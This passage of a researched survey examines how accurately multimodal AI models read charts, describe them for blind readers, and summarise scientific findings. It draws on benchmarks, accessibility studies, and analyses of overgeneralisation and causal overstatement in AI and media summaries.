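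The Visual Consistency Score also penalises good summaries. "North lost visitors every year, while South gained a few" may be all a reader needs, but nobody could redraw the chart from it. A list of all eight values would score better without mentioning either trend. The human-written VisText captions scored lower than the trained model's partly because they often described only whether values rose or fell, so the charts redrawn from them were too simple. The score mostly measures whether a caption could replace the chart, which matters more for alt text than for a one-sentence finding in a research digest.

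The training data also lack multi-panel figures, which the researchers removed, and heatmaps, which aren't among their nine chart types. Both are common among ChartFI's research charts.

### Training on pairs of similar charts

A model can learn to write in the style of accurate captions without looking more closely at the chart. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, tried to prevent this with ChartCF, which trains a model on pairs of similar-looking charts that have different answers to the same question. GPT-5 made the second chart by editing the code behind the first, changing only what affected the answer.

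For the library chart, the question might be "Which library had more visits in 2025?" In the original chart, I₁, the answer A₁ is North. In the altered chart, I₂, South's bar is taller, so the answer A₂ is South. Training compares the probability p that the model gives an answer with the probability p₀ it gave before training:

r(A, I) = log [p(A | I) / p₀(A | I)]

It then minimises

loss = −log σ(β[r(A₁, I₁) − r(A₂, I₁)]) − log σ(β[r(A₁, I₁) − r(A₁, I₂)])

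Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences count. The first term rewards the model for favoring "North" over "South" when given the original chart. The second rewards it for giving "North" a higher probability with the original chart than with the altered one, which it can't do if it ignores the image.

Training on only 4,000 pairs of charts raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on CharXiv from 61.4% to 68.9%. Ordinary training raised it to 65.1% with the same 8,000 charts and to 67.4% with 300,000 questions, so comparing the paired charts seems to have helped. The newer Qwen3-VL gained less, from 73.6% to 75.4%, and got slightly worse on two of the other four tests.

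ChartCF worked only when the change was easy to see. Training on the 5,000 pairs that looked least alike gave 69.3%, but training on the 5,000 most similar pairs gave 61.8%, almost no improvement. Bao and colleagues therefore discarded the most similar pairs, even though small differences, such as a bar at 55 instead of 60, cause many value errors. They also trained only the language model, leaving the visual encoder and the adapter unchanged, so the training couldn't improve how the encoder represents fine detail. All five tests used questions, so the effect on descriptions is unknown.

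### Measuring the image with tools

Some models can run code while they answer, which lets them crop and enlarge part of a chart or measure it in pixels. In the library chart example, row 280 (a value of 60) and row 290 (a value of 55) fell in the same 28-pixel patch. If the model enlarges that part of the image by a factor of four, the rows are 40 pixels apart and must fall in different patches. Code can also find the row where the bar's colour begins and calculate the bar's value directly from it.

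Two sets of online notes on Anthropic's 2026 system cards, *Section 6* and *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, give scores on CharXiv's reasoning questions with and without tools. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 51% |
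| Claude Fable 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 41% |

Tools add fewer points to scores as models improve, but they still remove close to half of the wrong answers. On Chartography, Anthropic's results imply that tools remove 70% to 76% of them. The effect is probably larger there because Chartography focuses on values that a reader has to measure.

Tools that enlarge or measure parts of a figure help less when a model's errors have another cause. In CrossPanel, giving a model enlarged sections of a figure barely increased the number of results it read correctly, because it was often looking at the wrong part. Code can measure a bar to the exact pixel and still produce a wrong label if the model chose the wrong library. On *AgentVista* (2026), a test of difficult everyday images, image tools alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score only from 18.2% to 20.1%.

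A model may also gain nothing from calling a tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) describes a model that ran code before naming the material of a glove in a photograph. The code supplied no new visual evidence, and a model without tools answered correctly on its first attempt. Training a model to use tools doesn't guarantee better chart reading either. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists CharXiv scores of 37.3% to 43.5% for four such models. Two scored below Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary open model that scored 41.2%.

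### Choosing a method, and publishing the data

For charts without printed values, the evidence best supports using a strong model with tools. Tools help less when the values are printed, because the main risk is then attaching a number to the wrong mark. Extracting the chart's data into a table makes that mistake easier to find, since a person can check each number against its row and column.

Merging is worthwhile only if the readings vary. If a model extracts the same table three times and gets the same values each time, another 17 attempts would add little, whether or not the values are right. Training makes most sense for an organisation that must run a small model on its own computers, for example to keep medical or financial charts private, and whose charts resemble the training examples.

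If the publisher supplies the underlying data with the chart, software can take the values from the table instead of reading them from the image, but the description can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested C2TFEC on VisText charts with the true data tables in place of the recovered ones, and the scores for the three groups of captions rose by only 0.6, 0.1 and 1.4 points. The recovered tables were already fairly accurate, and the automatic checkers may have missed some of the improvement. GPT-4 may also have made mistakes even with the correct numbers.

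A model given the correct numbers in a table can still overstate a change or invent a cause. It may also rely more on the image than on the table, as the small open models in Tonglet and colleagues' tests did with misleading charts.

The table needs definitions as well as numbers. Without Pew's note, for example, a model couldn't tell from the table that the turnout figures were self-reported.

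## Descriptions for readers who cannot see the chart

Publishing the underlying data lets readers check a description, but many charts come without data or even alt text. When a screen reader reaches a chart that nobody has described, the listener learns little more than that there is an image. A multimodal model can describe the chart within seconds, but a blind listener can't compare that description with the chart.

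### Missing and thin alt text

WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, ran an automated check of a million home pages and found images without alt text on 55.5% of them. Nearly a third of the images had alt text that was missing, repetitive or questionable, such as a file name or just the word "image".

Those figures cover every kind of image. For charts in particular, *MatplotAlt* (Nylund, Mankoff and Potluri, 2025) cites a study of 100,000 computational notebooks, which are documents that combine code, text and results. In that study, 99.81% of the images generated by code had no alt text. One reason is that sighted authors rarely come across alt text. *Alt4Blind* (Moured, Farooqui and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with six people about describing charts. The three without accessibility training were unfamiliar with alt text because web pages hide it.

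Alt text often leaves out the main point. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* cites an analysis of human-computer interaction papers in which only 31% of the alt texts gave major trends or comparisons. Captions for blind readers should focus on overall trends and statistics, according to an MIT News report on the study behind the four semantic levels.

Language models usually include trends and statistics when they describe charts, but these details may be wrong. Nylund and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, describe 100 VisText charts, and 81 of the descriptions contained a factual error. The number fell to 43 when the model also received the data table and a template description that software had computed from the chart. Many of the remaining errors came from the template, which didn't recognise area charts.

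One of the researchers who worked out the error categories uses a screen reader full time. The team separated "nonsense", which a reader can recognise without the chart, from "deceptive" errors, which fit in with the rest of the text. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that only one of two line plots had a distinct spike, when both had one at the same place. It made deceptive errors in 22 of the 100 descriptions and wrote no nonsense. An older and much smaller model wrote nonsense in 13 and made no deceptive errors, although it often attached values to the wrong item. Newer models make fewer errors, but readers are less likely to notice the ones that remain.

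### A wage-theft chart, described and redrawn

Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, followed one chart through a series of descriptions and redrawings. Elavsky had made it in 2017 to compare the money that Americans lose each year to four property crimes with the wages that employers illegally withhold. A model described the chart, then drew a new one from the description alone. The researchers repeated both steps, each time in a new chat, and asked for a third description. They did this once with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) throughout and once with Claude Sonnet 4. The values are in billions of dollars:

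| | Original chart | ChatGPT's third description | Claude's third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Car theft | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Burglary | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Larceny | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Wage theft | >19 | 19.1 | 19 |
| Source | "FBI, EPF" | None given | FBI and Economic Policy Institute |

The ">" marked 19 billion as the lowest estimate in the source's model, since nobody knew the exact amount. Elavsky had made the chart partly to draw attention to that lack of data. Both models kept the lower bound in their first descriptions, as "> $19 billion" and "over $19 billion", but it had become an exact figure by the second, probably because drawing a bar requires a definite height. Claude's other values changed later, when it described a chart that had no numbers on its bars.

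The source name changed too. Elavsky's chart has a typo, "EPF" instead of "EPI" for the Economic Policy Institute. The paper's main text says that both models corrected this immediately, but in the appendix transcripts, ChatGPT's first description repeated "EPF" and Claude's gave the correct full name followed by the wrong initials. At the end, Elavsky and Bearfield asked each model to restore the original design and describe it for a blind user. Both restored "over" or "more than" 19 billion, but gave the source as the "Economic Policy Foundation", so a reader who wanted to look up the figures would have searched for the wrong organisation.

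A reader could have caught some of the other errors with arithmetic. Claude's second description puts wage theft at more than triple the four crimes combined, and later at more than 40% above them. Its totals, 19 and 13.5, support only the second claim. Claude's third description gives the total for the four crimes as 13.5, but the values it lists add up to 14.5. Arithmetic can't recover the ">" missing from ChatGPT's description, however, because 19.1 is consistent with everything else in it.

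Questioning the model didn't help much either. Elavsky and Bearfield told Claude that its description of the original chart was wrong, without saying how. Claude replied that the wage-theft bar seemed to run off the edge of the image, and added this to the description. After a second complaint, it removed the claim. After a third, it asked the user to point out the errors. When the researchers answered that they were blind and couldn't, Claude eventually said it was unsure whether the chart had bars at all, although it had described them confidently until then. The numbers never changed, but a blind user would have had several conflicting accounts of the design and no way to choose between them.

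Elavsky and Bearfield use two terms for this situation. "Verification disability" means that a system gives people no adequate way to check its output and decide how far to trust it. The term follows the social model of disability, in which barriers in the environment disable people, so it also covers a sighted person who receives only the description. "Compelled reliance" means that users have no reasonable alternative to trusting the output. It arises even when a model is mostly right, because users would be worse off constantly distrusting the model than trusting it, so they accept its occasional errors.

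The paper is a self-described provocation, not a controlled experiment. It was designed to elicit failures with one chosen chart. Most of the numerical errors came after the chart was redrawn, a step that an ordinary reader of alt text doesn't need. The first descriptions got all five amounts right, though neither mentioned that the bars grew downwards.

### 1,224 descriptions, with and without the data

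The July 2026 study by Eliza and Rahman is more systematic. They took 102 charts and gave each to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in four ways:

- the image together with whatever accessible material came with it, such as a data table, a caption or alt text
- that material without the image
- the image alone
- the image with a notice that the other material existed but had been withheld

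This produced 1,224 descriptions. For the 76 charts with suitable reference data, software extracted the numbers from every claim the model had labelled "direct", meaning explicitly supported by the input. Of the 4,210 numbers, 77.5% matched a value in the reference data. The table gives each model's match rate and its change in percentage points when the model received more material, with the uncertainty range in brackets.

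| Model | Numbers matched | Adding text and tables to the image | Adding the image to text and tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | +1.7 (−3.8 to 6.9) | −4.8 (−9.0 to −1.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | +4.5 (0.1 to 9.2) | +0.4 (−3.9 to 4.7) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.3% | +6.6 (1.1 to 12.3) | −0.2 (−4.9 to 4.9) |

Text and tables helped GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, though GPT-5.4's gain could be close to zero. Gemini matched fewer numbers when it received the image as well as the text. The accessible material ranged from a full data table to a short alt text, so the study can't show which part helped.

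The unmatched 22.5% of numbers probably include some correct sums and differences, because the prompt allowed models to label a claim as direct if it was "directly calculable" from the material. "North had 22,000 more visits than South in 2025" is true of the library chart, but no cell in the table contains 22,000.

The reference data can also differ from the chart. One scatter plot shows the flipper length and body mass of 342 penguins, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini each gave that number in one of their descriptions. The table has 344 rows, but the plot omits two that lack a measurement. An exact comparison with the table would count 342 as an error, but the study's 2% tolerance would allow it, provided the reference data included a total to compare it with.

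That tolerance can hide real errors too, because it is always at least 0.5. If the wage-theft chart had been in the study, with its values in billions, every changed number in the table above would have passed. Even Claude's 0.5 for robbery, which is 47% too high, would have matched 0.34. If the table is long, a wrong number may also match an unrelated value by chance.

A matched number can still be part of a false claim. Claude's second description of the wage-theft chart says that larceny caused the highest losses among the four crimes, "followed by auto theft at $3.8 billion, burglary at $4.1 billion". Both amounts are correct, but burglary should come before auto theft. A listener who remembers only the order will remember it wrongly. The match rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy, and is most useful for comparing the same model with and without extra material.

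The models also had to write a section called "Real-World Significance", and they labelled 73.9% of its claims as speculative, compared with 13.8% in the section on the chart's context. A claim counted as speculative if it came from general knowledge instead of the material supplied, so it could still be true. The prompt encouraged such claims by asking what would happen if the trend continued. The models labelled their own claims and nobody checked the labels, so some claims labelled as direct may also have come from general knowledge.

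A model's own rating of its evidence also seems to be a poor guide. Before writing, each model scored the available evidence from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 1.83 with the image alone to 2.86 when the same image came with a notice that other material had been withheld. The other two models' scores also rose, and none of the three became consistently more cautious in its descriptions. Eliza and Rahman did not test the descriptions or labels with blind readers.

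### Showing where descriptions disagree

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave nine difficult images to 15 blind people who regularly use AI image descriptions and asked them to point out anything unreliable. Three of the images were data graphics: a map with numbers, a stacked bar chart and a photograph of a chart on a screen.

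For each image, participants received either a single description, a list of nine descriptions (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), or a merged version of the nine with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. For the library chart, the merged text might give North's visits in 2025 as "55,000 (5 of 9) or 60,000 (4 of 9)".

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
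|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People given the merged text and summary flagged about five times as many claims as those given a single description. About 88% of the factual claims flagged by the first group were wrong or speculative, compared with 78% for the second. Part of the increase in flagged claims comes from nine descriptions containing more errors than one. Chen, Iyer and Pavel don't report what share of all the errors people found, so the fivefold figure doesn't measure how much better people became at detecting errors in any one description.

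When participants had only one description, they based 13 of their 24 flags on missing detail and five on hesitant wording. One participant judged a description of the bar chart very reliable because it sounded factual and had no "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had among the most factual errors in the study. These readers judged the style because they had little else to go on. When they had several descriptions, they based more than 90% of their flags on inconsistency between them, which is better evidence than style.

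Inconsistency between descriptions can also mislead readers. One participant distrusted a correct figure for Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. The opposite mistake, trusting an error because all nine descriptions share it, is harder to notice because the error would look like agreement, as it would in merged readings of a chart.

Lower trust is an improvement only if the description deserves less trust. The researchers chose images likely to cause errors, so some extra doubt was justified. The study can't show whether people would also lose trust in an accurate description of a simple chart, where the models' descriptions might differ only in which details they include. Still, 14 of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description. Most disliked the plain list, because a screen reader reads nine descriptions one after another and the listener has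 to remember them all.

### How blind readers check a description

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) found that blind people check a tool's output against other apps and devices, use their other senses, first try a tool where mistakes matter little, and choose when to involve a sighted person. They can't check a bar on a screen by touch, as they could the shape of a medicine bottle, so for charts they depend more on other tools and other people.

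Some systems provide a non-visual version of the chart itself. Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *MAIDR Meets AI*, let blind and low-vision users switch between a model's answers, text, braille and sonification, which turns data into sound. Some participants explored a chart by sound first and then asked the model specific questions. If a higher pitch stood for more visits, a listener would hear North's line fall and could reject a description of it as rising. Telling 55,000 from 60,000 by ear would be much harder. The sound also has to come from the underlying data, not from a table a model extracted.

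A data table allows exact checks, but using one takes effort. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, studied how 12 blind people verify AI output in spreadsheets. A screen reader moves through a spreadsheet one cell at a time and gives no easy overview. Checking "North had the highest count" in the library table means listening to eight numbers. A reader would need to sort or filter a table with hundreds of rows first.

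References to the source have a similar limitation. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) points out that opening a raw data file or returning to the original PDF may not be a practical way for a blind reader to check an answer. It presents a reading tool for scientific documents that links each answer to the records behind it, and it treats helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking as separate measures.

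*Making Charts Speak* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2026) tested a chart-reading assistant with 15 blind and low-vision people. The assistant answered 94% of their 185 questions correctly, which leaves about 11 wrong answers, yet they rated their satisfaction between 4.87 and 5 out of 5. Near-perfect ratings therefore don't show that every answer was correct. The assistant has built-in checks, such as whether the slices of a pie chart add up to a full circle. That check can catch a misread slice but not two slices with their labels swapped.

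### Imperfect access or none

For many charts, the alternative to a model's description is no description. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, a right answer is worth G to the reader, and acting on a wrong one costs H. If the reader can't tell which answers are wrong, using the model is better than having nothing when

p × G > (1 − p) × H

At 94% accuracy, a system's answers do more good than harm overall unless a wrong answer does more than about 16 times as much harm as a right one does good. For someone deciding whether a paper is worth reading, the harm would be well below that limit. But one of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants used their system on a map of a tornado's predicted path, where one wrong city could matter far more than 16 correct ones.

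Kientsch, Neuhauss and Mallona (2026) take a similar position from experience in *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics*. Kientsch is a blind bioinformatician who works with screen readers, braille and audio. The three write that model descriptions have made older figures without alt text more usable, but that models often invent labels, misread axes and confidently describe unsupported trends. They find the descriptions useful only as a "first-pass aid" when the code and records behind a figure are unavailable. They recommend comparing several models and asking colleagues, but acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

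Elavsky and Bearfield are more critical and suggest that people who publish charts should sometimes avoid using generative models for accessibility. I think this is better advice for publishers than for readers. Publishers can see the chart, have the data, and know why the chart exists, so they can write a description without a model. Readers often have only a model's description, and would lose access to the chart if they avoided models.

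Publishers can also give blind readers something more exact than a description of the plot. Kientsch and colleagues propose a "decision record" for each plot in an analysis, which lists the question, the numbers, the decision and any remaining doubt. In their example, a sighted analyst would look at the shapes in a plot to decide which cells to exclude from a study. The record shows that one cut-off removes 5 cells, another removes 57, and a different method would have flagged 173. Sighted readers could only estimate the first two numbers from the plot and wouldn't find the third there.

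## AI summaries as a route from research papers to readers

Sighted readers often depend on descriptions too, because many learn about a study from a summary and never open the paper. The summary can mislead them even if its writer read every chart correctly. For example, the library chart shows that visits to North fell between 2022 and 2025. Summarizing this as "Libraries are losing visitors" extends the finding to other libraries and years, and it isn't even true of South.

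### How many people use AI summaries

Many researchers use AI to find and digest papers, but it isn't yet their main route. Jarvis and Penny (2025), in *Researchers’ Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions*, surveyed 3,825 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. In the survey, 23% said they typically use AI tools to find research, compared with 65% for specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. About 4% relied mainly or entirely on AI.

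Other surveys report higher figures, partly because they cover more than finding papers. Nearly half of the 10,480 researchers Springer Nature surveyed in March 2026 said they frequently use AI to gather information and edit, according to its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026).

In a 2025 survey by Elsevier, another publisher, 58% of researchers had used AI for work and 61% use it to find and summarise new studies, according to *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026). Evans doesn't say which group the 61% is a share of, but it is unlikely to be everyone surveyed, since it is larger than the share who had used AI for work at all. *Researcher of the Future*, a digest of the same survey by sanand0, reports 3,234 respondents and puts the share who had used AI for any purpose at 84%. The share of all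 researchers who use AI to find and summarise studies could therefore be about 35% (61% of 58%) or about 51% (61% of 84%).

Most of these researchers use general chatbots. Of those who told Jarvis and Penny which AI tools they used to find research, 83% named ChatGPT. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* reports that Wiley, a third publisher, found that on average only 11% of researchers had heard of each specialised research tool it asked about.

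People mostly see AI summaries in search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search pages, and 13% used chatbots for news. In an October 2025 Pew survey, 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 46% from news organisations and 85% from doctors and other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Neither survey included questions specifically about research findings, so the results don't show how many people learn about studies this way.

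They also give little evidence of how often readers open the source. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a researcher there, reports that about 4% of people across 27 markets often click through from chatbots to news sites, compared with 19% from search engines. Most of that difference is because few people use chatbots for news. About 10% do so in a given week, so as many as four in ten of these users may click through often, if they remember correctly.

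Browsing records, which are better evidence than memory, suggest that people seldom check search summaries. In March 2025, Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the source that Google cited, though an unsupported claim can still be true.

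### Summaries that go beyond the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a finding:

- It drops the group that the researchers studied. "In this sample, most patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
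- It changes a result from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample sounds like a general fact.
- It turns a result into a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking other treatments. In its summary, Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease and left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the other treatments.

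All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained at least one broad statement of these kinds. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
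| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

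They conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralised and that the Claude models did not. Among the newer models, the difference is small. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 broad summaries (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 (p = 0.064), so only ChatGPT-4.5 fell below the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries still contained twice as many broad statements as the original abstracts.

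The counts also don't measure how many summaries were false, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the wording of the original and did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, points out that under this rule even a change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation. In one case, an abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not". Few readers would act differently because of that change, but the summary of the dulaglutide trial could affect how someone treats a teenager with diabetes.

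### One result on its way to the news

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the 100 full articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. They plotted the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, so a value of 1 means no difference. Each row of the plot has a dot for the odds ratio and a line for its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The values below follow from the published regression results:

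| Summaries compared with the experts' | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 4.85 | 3.1 to 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| ChatGPT-4, first test | 3.5 | 1.8 to 6.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, second test | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, third test | 6.5 | 3.1 to 13 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 6.3 to 46 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 8.6 to 99 |

In the abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee give only the first row, with its confidence interval. They leave out the subgroups, so the abstract doesn't show the difference between 2 and 29. They also write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, which isn't what an odds ratio of 4.85 means. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of the models' summaries, or 2.7 times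 the experts' rate.

The same confusion leads to an impossible figure elsewhere in the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee write that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad conclusions. The share containing them rose from 20% of the abstracts to 89% of the summaries, and a share that starts at 20% can rise at most fivefold.

Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, an item on a science news site, reports that the researchers analysed 4,900 summaries of abstracts and found them "five times more likely" to overgeneralise than human experts. It omits the number of summaries in that comparison, which was 600, all of full articles and written by versions of three models. The other 4,300 summaries had no expert version to compare with. The item also omits the word "nearly" before "five times" and the confidence interval.

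When asked for accuracy in the same study, Llama 3.3 added a broad statement to 73 of its 100 summaries, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8. The study's abstract gives a range of 26% to 73% for three named models, which Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reduced to "up to 73 per cent". Wilkins then wrote in the Futurism article *AI Chatbots Are Becoming Even Worse At Summarizing Data* that as many as 73% of "seemingly reliable answers from AI chatbots" could be inaccurate. This applied one model's worst result, from one prompt and 100 medical abstracts, to chatbot answers in general, and it treated broader statements as inaccurate ones.

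Some accounts kept these details. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* mentions both the 200 abstracts and the 100 articles. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, correctly limits the comparison with experts to three models and 100 articles, but still describes the odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely".

Nothing suggests that AI wrote any of these items, so people can leave out an interval, a denominator or a subgroup without using it. A multimodal model working from the plot could make further mistakes. It might make a label error by attributing DeepSeek's 29 to all the models together, or it might omit the lines on either side of a dot, much as the models in Elavsky and Bearfield's experiment dropped the ">" from the wage-theft figure. A later writer would have to go back to the plot to notice either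 mistake.

### Summaries that turn a correlation into a cause

The newest models Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania have since tested newer ones on a different kind of overstatement. Their paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), and Silicon Canals describes the experiments in detail.

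Isch and colleagues worked with cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time. Such a study can show that people who use social media more are also more anxious, but generally not that one causes the other. The researchers had 1,105 US graduates each read an abstract and summarise what the study had found. The original abstracts used causal language. Some people received a version with a note explaining that the design couldn't establish causes, some received that note and further feedback labelled as coming from AI, and others received an abstract rewritten without causal wording. GPT-4.1 summarised the same texts. The table gives the share of summaries that made a causal claim.

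| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with a note on the design | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with the note and AI feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

When an abstract made no causal claim, GPT-4.1 added one about nine times in ten, but it responded much more strongly than people did to an explicit warning. Isch and colleagues caution against ranking the model against the human participants, who were ordinary graduates rather than professional summarisers of research.

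In a follow-up, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarised 100 articles with four different prompts. When told to use plain language or explain a study's real-world significance, all five models made more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts did. When they were told to be cautious, the average fell to 5%, and every model except GPT-4.1 improved. Giving the models the full paper instead of the abstract made no detectable difference.

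This doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired. Their prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies without specifying which, while this one asked for caution and was tested mostly on newer models. Illingworth describes another study from 2026, with six models and 100 articles, in which warnings in the prompt also reduced causal overstatement. In practice, though, people who want a research digest usually ask for something short, plain and relevant, and two of those requests made the newer models worse.

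### The Science press team's test

The press office of the journal *Science* sends journalists short summaries of forthcoming papers. In December 2023, it began a year-long test of whether ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid chatbot, could write them. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, describes it in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, published by The Last Word on Nothing. Each week, the team asked ChatGPT to summarise papers its writers had already covered, using three prompts: one general, one aimed at journalists and one modelled on the team's own template. The writer of each published summary then rated ChatGPT's versions from one to five on whether they could run in the press package and how compelling they were.

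CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the SciPak team's report, which concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak’s standards". In Eisenstadt's most worrying example, a paper in *Science Advances* had found a correlation between higher body mass in childhood and schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", which presented the correlation as causal and left out the adult result. Eisenstadt says that an editor would have had to read the whole study to catch this.

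ChatGPT also failed when the team asked it to summarize two papers together, covering only one of them. That is a bad sign for research digests, which often combine several studies. ChatGPT did better with review articles, probably because a person had already explained the findings.

The raters knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, and they were comparing them with their own work. Eisenstadt defends this choice, arguing that only someone who knew the paper would notice if a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. But it makes the ratings weak evidence of how a neutral reader would have compared the two. temilib's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* quotes the team's acknowledgment in its report that it couldn't rule out human bias and that the results concern its own house style. ChatGPT Plus is also a subscription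 rather than a particular model, and the models it offered in 2024 are now long out of date. The results from 2026 are better evidence about causal claims, and for some prompts they are no more reassuring.

### What summary tools do with figures

Peters and Chin-Yee, Isch and colleagues, and the Science team all judged the wording of summaries, but none checked separately whether a number or trend taken from a figure was right. *RIGOURATE* (2026) comes closer, because it uses multimodal models to check claims against a paper's figures as well as its text. But it scores the claims researchers make in their own papers, not claims in AI summaries. The error rates for chart descriptions and for research summaries therefore come from separate experiments and can't simply be added together.

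How much a summary draws on a paper's charts depends on the tool. A multimodal model that receives the pages as images can read the plots, with the kinds of error that chart benchmarks measure. A tool that extracts only text gets the captions and any numbers the researchers wrote out, but not the bars or curves. Other tools leave figures out entirely. In *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents*, Kumar, Leutner and Kläui (2026) say this is true of OpenScholar, which answers questions from a large collection of open-access papers. They note that figures hold the key results of most experimental papers.

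Kumar and colleagues work in spintronics, the study of devices that use spin, a magnetic property of electrons. They built a search tool for about 10,000 documents containing 63,825 figures and tested two ways of finding the right figure for a question. Both methods turn the question into a vector and look for figures with similar vectors, but one computes each figure's vector from its caption and the other from the image.

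For 100 questions, each about one figure, caption search put the right figure among the top ten results 92 times and first 85 times. Image search, tested with three encoders, put it in the top ten only four or five times. Ten random figures would include the right one about once in 6,400 tries, so the image vectors contained some information, but not nearly enough to be useful. All three encoders did better when the researchers used them to search the captions instead of the images.

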